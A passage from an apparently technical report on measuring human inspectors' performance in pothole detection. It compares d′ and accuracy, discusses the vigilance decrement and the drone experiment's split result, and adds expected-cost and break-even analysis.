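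Lapses of attention can lower d′ even when the inspector, while looking, sees potholes as well as before. Suppose an inspector with H = 0.84 and F = 0.16 starts passing one image in five without looking at it. H falls to 0.67 and F to 0.13, so d′ falls from 2.0 to 1.6 and c rises from 0 to 0.35 (own calculation). At a base rate of 30%, accuracy falls only from 84% to 81%. In this case, a break or a shorter shift might help more than a clearer display.

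Researchers can separate these causes by varying how strong the targets are. Weak targets become harder to detect if sensitivity falls, but a lapse makes people miss even obvious ones. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment of this kind that found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. When other researchers applied the method to a larger set of data, they found evidence of lapses rather than lower sensitivity.

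A new experiment suggests that sensitivity can fall, at least in very fast tasks. In *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested 595 students who watched for a zero among letters that flashed about once a second. The task lasted nine minutes and was split into five blocks. After each block, half the students saw a score for it, while the others got an equally long pause without a score.

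d′ fell by 0.17 per block without scores, but by only 0.03 with them. The published coefficients imply that, without scores, the hit rate fell by about 3 percentage points per block while the false-alarm rate rose by about 0.4 points. Neither a stricter criterion nor letting items pass unseen would raise the false-alarm rate, but guessing could.

A pothole survey that shows one image every 20 seconds is much slower, so these results may not carry over. Evidence from real work is scarce. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (2024) counts 608 publications on the vigilance decrement in the Medline database, but only four studies of people doing their actual jobs. Two of these studied radar operators, and only one of them found a decrement.

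If a test has no control group whose aid stays reliable, the tester should not attribute a late drop in d′ to the aid. The tester should be especially careful when there are almost no false alarms.

### The split result in the drone experiment

In the drone experiment, the group that saw the text balloon had a significantly higher d′ in the storm than the group with no cue (adjusted p = 0.04). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (F(4,111) = 1.62, p = 0.18). Okamura and Yamada concluded that their hypothesis, that cues improve performance, held for d′ but not for accuracy. A reader could easily infer from this that d′ is the more sensitive measure.

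The results do not show this, because the two tests make different comparisons. The first compares the groups with the highest and lowest average d′. The second checks for any difference among all five groups, and the three in the middle were fairly similar. A difference between two groups can be significant even when the test across all five is not.

A fair comparison would apply both tests to both measures. The missing results can be estimated from the published averages, standard errors and group sizes. For the five-group accuracy test, this method gives an F of 1.58, close to the published 1.62. The estimated values in the table were calculated for this report from rounded figures.

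| Test in the storm | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Text balloon against no cue | t = 2.97, adjusted p = 0.04 (published) | t ≈ 2.3, adjusted p ≈ 0.2 (estimated) |
| All five groups | F ≈ 2.2, p ≈ 0.07 (estimated) | F = 1.62, p = 0.18 (published) |

The adjustment corrects for the ten pairwise comparisons possible among five groups. Without it, the difference in accuracy between the text and no-cue groups would have a p-value of about 0.02.

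By these estimates, the measures differ much less than the published results suggest. The gap between the text and no-cue groups is about 0.75 standard deviations for d′ and 0.6 for accuracy. An analyst with the original data could test whether d′ separates the groups better by bootstrapping by person and counting how often the gap is larger for d′.

In the storm, only one of the five groups was more accurate than someone who passed every image would have been. At the stated base rate of 0.3, that person would be right 70% of the time. The group with the text balloon was right 72% of the time, and the no-cue group only 60%.

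This comparison is approximate because Okamura and Yamada do not say how many of the six checkpoints in the storm results had potholes. If the proportion was the same as on the whole route, where 10 of 30 checkpoints had them, the number was two and the figure is 67%, but with three it would be only 50%.

Even so, the no-cue group did something more useful than passing every image. Its average d′ of 0.38 was clearly above zero. If H was 0.60 and F was 0.40, the group made 12 misses and 28 false alarms per 100 images. Passing everything would have produced fewer errors (30 misses and no false alarms) but found no potholes.

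### The case for each measure

Accuracy's main advantage is that it is easy to understand. It also needs no assumptions about evidence curves and no correction for perfect scores. It remains meaningful when a team combines two very different inspectors, a case the standard model for d′ describes poorly. If the base rate and people's behavior are the same in service as in the test, accuracy also predicts how many errors the client will get.

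Accuracy gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight, and it can be high even for a team that finds nothing. A report can show this by giving the team's accuracy alongside the accuracy it would have if it passed every item.

"Accuracy" needs a definition too. Robison and colleagues told students their "accuracy" after each block, but calculated it as the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. A student who never pressed the key would have scored 0%, although 83% of their decisions would have been correct. This measure doesn't depend on the base rate, but it does change with the criterion. In the first table, it would be 0.68 for the neutral team and 0.48 for the strict one, even though they have the same d′.

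d′ is the better measure for finding out whether a team has become less able to distinguish defective items from sound ones, and not just more cautious. Without it, a tester might send a cautious inspector for training in pothole recognition when clearer instructions would have been enough. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (2025), researchers on vigilance still rely too much on hit rates and accuracy and make too little use of d′ and the criterion.

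d′ can mislead when the assumptions of its underlying model don't hold. If the signal and noise distributions differ in width, or the false alarm rate is close to zero, a change in the criterion can look like a change in d′. The model also assumes that the inspector already has the evidence. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (2019) describes screening as a search followed by a decision. A screener can miss a knife by never looking at that corner of the bag, or by looking and judging the evidence too weak, and d′ cannot distinguish these two kinds of miss.

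Since the objections differ, a report should include both measures alongside the counts for each period.

### Adding the cost of errors

Neither measure reflects how serious each kind of error is. If C_miss is the cost of a miss and C_fa the cost of a false alarm, the expected cost per item is

expected cost = p × (1 − H) × C_miss + (1 − p) × F × C_fa

Suppose a miss costs 20 times as much as a false alarm. With the cost of a false alarm set at 1, the next table compares four teams over 1,000 images (own calculations). The neutral team, the strict team and a team with the best possible criterion all have a d′ of 2. The fourth team passes every image.

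| Base rate | Team | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Neutral (c = 0) | 3.2 | 155 | 84% | 219 |
| 2% | Strict (c = 1) | 10 | 22 | 97% | 222 |
| 2% | Best criterion (c = 0.45) | 5.8 | 72 | 92% | 189 |
| 2% | Passes everything | 20 | 0 | 98% | 400 |
| 30% | Neutral (c = 0) | 48 | 111 | 84% | 1,063 |
| 30% | Strict (c = 1) | 150 | 16 | 83% | 3,016 |
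| 30% | Best criterion (c = −1.07) | 5.7 | 371 | 62% | 485 |
| 30% | Passes everything | 300 | 0 | 70% | 6,000 |

At a base rate of 2%, the neutral and strict teams cost almost the same, although their accuracy differs by 13 points. At 30%, their accuracy is almost the same, but the strict team costs nearly three times as much. The cheapest team at 30% also has the lowest accuracy of the four, because it accepts hundreds of false alarms to avoid expensive misses.

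Few clients can say exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The tester can instead calculate the cost ratio at which two teams cost the same. If team 1 has the higher hit and false-alarm rates, this ratio is

break-even ratio = [(1 − p) × (F₁ − F₂)] / [p × (H₁ − H₂)]

The break-even ratio for the neutral and strict teams is about 19.5 at a base rate of 2% and about 0.9 at 30%. The client then only has to decide whether a miss is more or less than that many times as serious as a wasted visit. For the no-cue group in the storm, with the rates assumed above, the break-even ratio against passing everything is about 1.6, so the group was worth having despite its lower accuracy if a missed pothole costs more than 1.6 times as much as a wasted visit.

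The table assumes that each team keeps its criterion when the base rate changes. *Signal detection for human error correction in quality control* (1995) relaxes this assumption by giving each inspector a "lability" between 0 and 1, where 0 means their error rates never change and 1 means they adjust fully to costs, rewards and the base rate. A tester can measure this adjustment by testing the same people at two base rates.

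Costs can also guide the decision on a single item. If a miss is 20 times as costly as a false alarm, reporting an item is worthwhile whenever its chance of being defective is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) uses a less rigid version of such a rule to judge how reasonable a person's past action was. The most reasonable action is the one with the highest expected value, given the information available to the person and the aid, but an action with nearly the same expected value counts as almost as reasonable. By that standard, passing an image with a 5% chance of a pothole is almost as reasonable as reporting it, but passing one with a 50% chance is hard to defend.

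This calculation should use the client's costs, although inspectors may act on their own costs, as Embrey pointed out. Incentives can also change how people search. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that rewards reduced the tendency to miss rare targets. A client who considers misses 20 times as serious as false alarms should therefore tell the inspectors this and avoid penalising them for every wasted visit.
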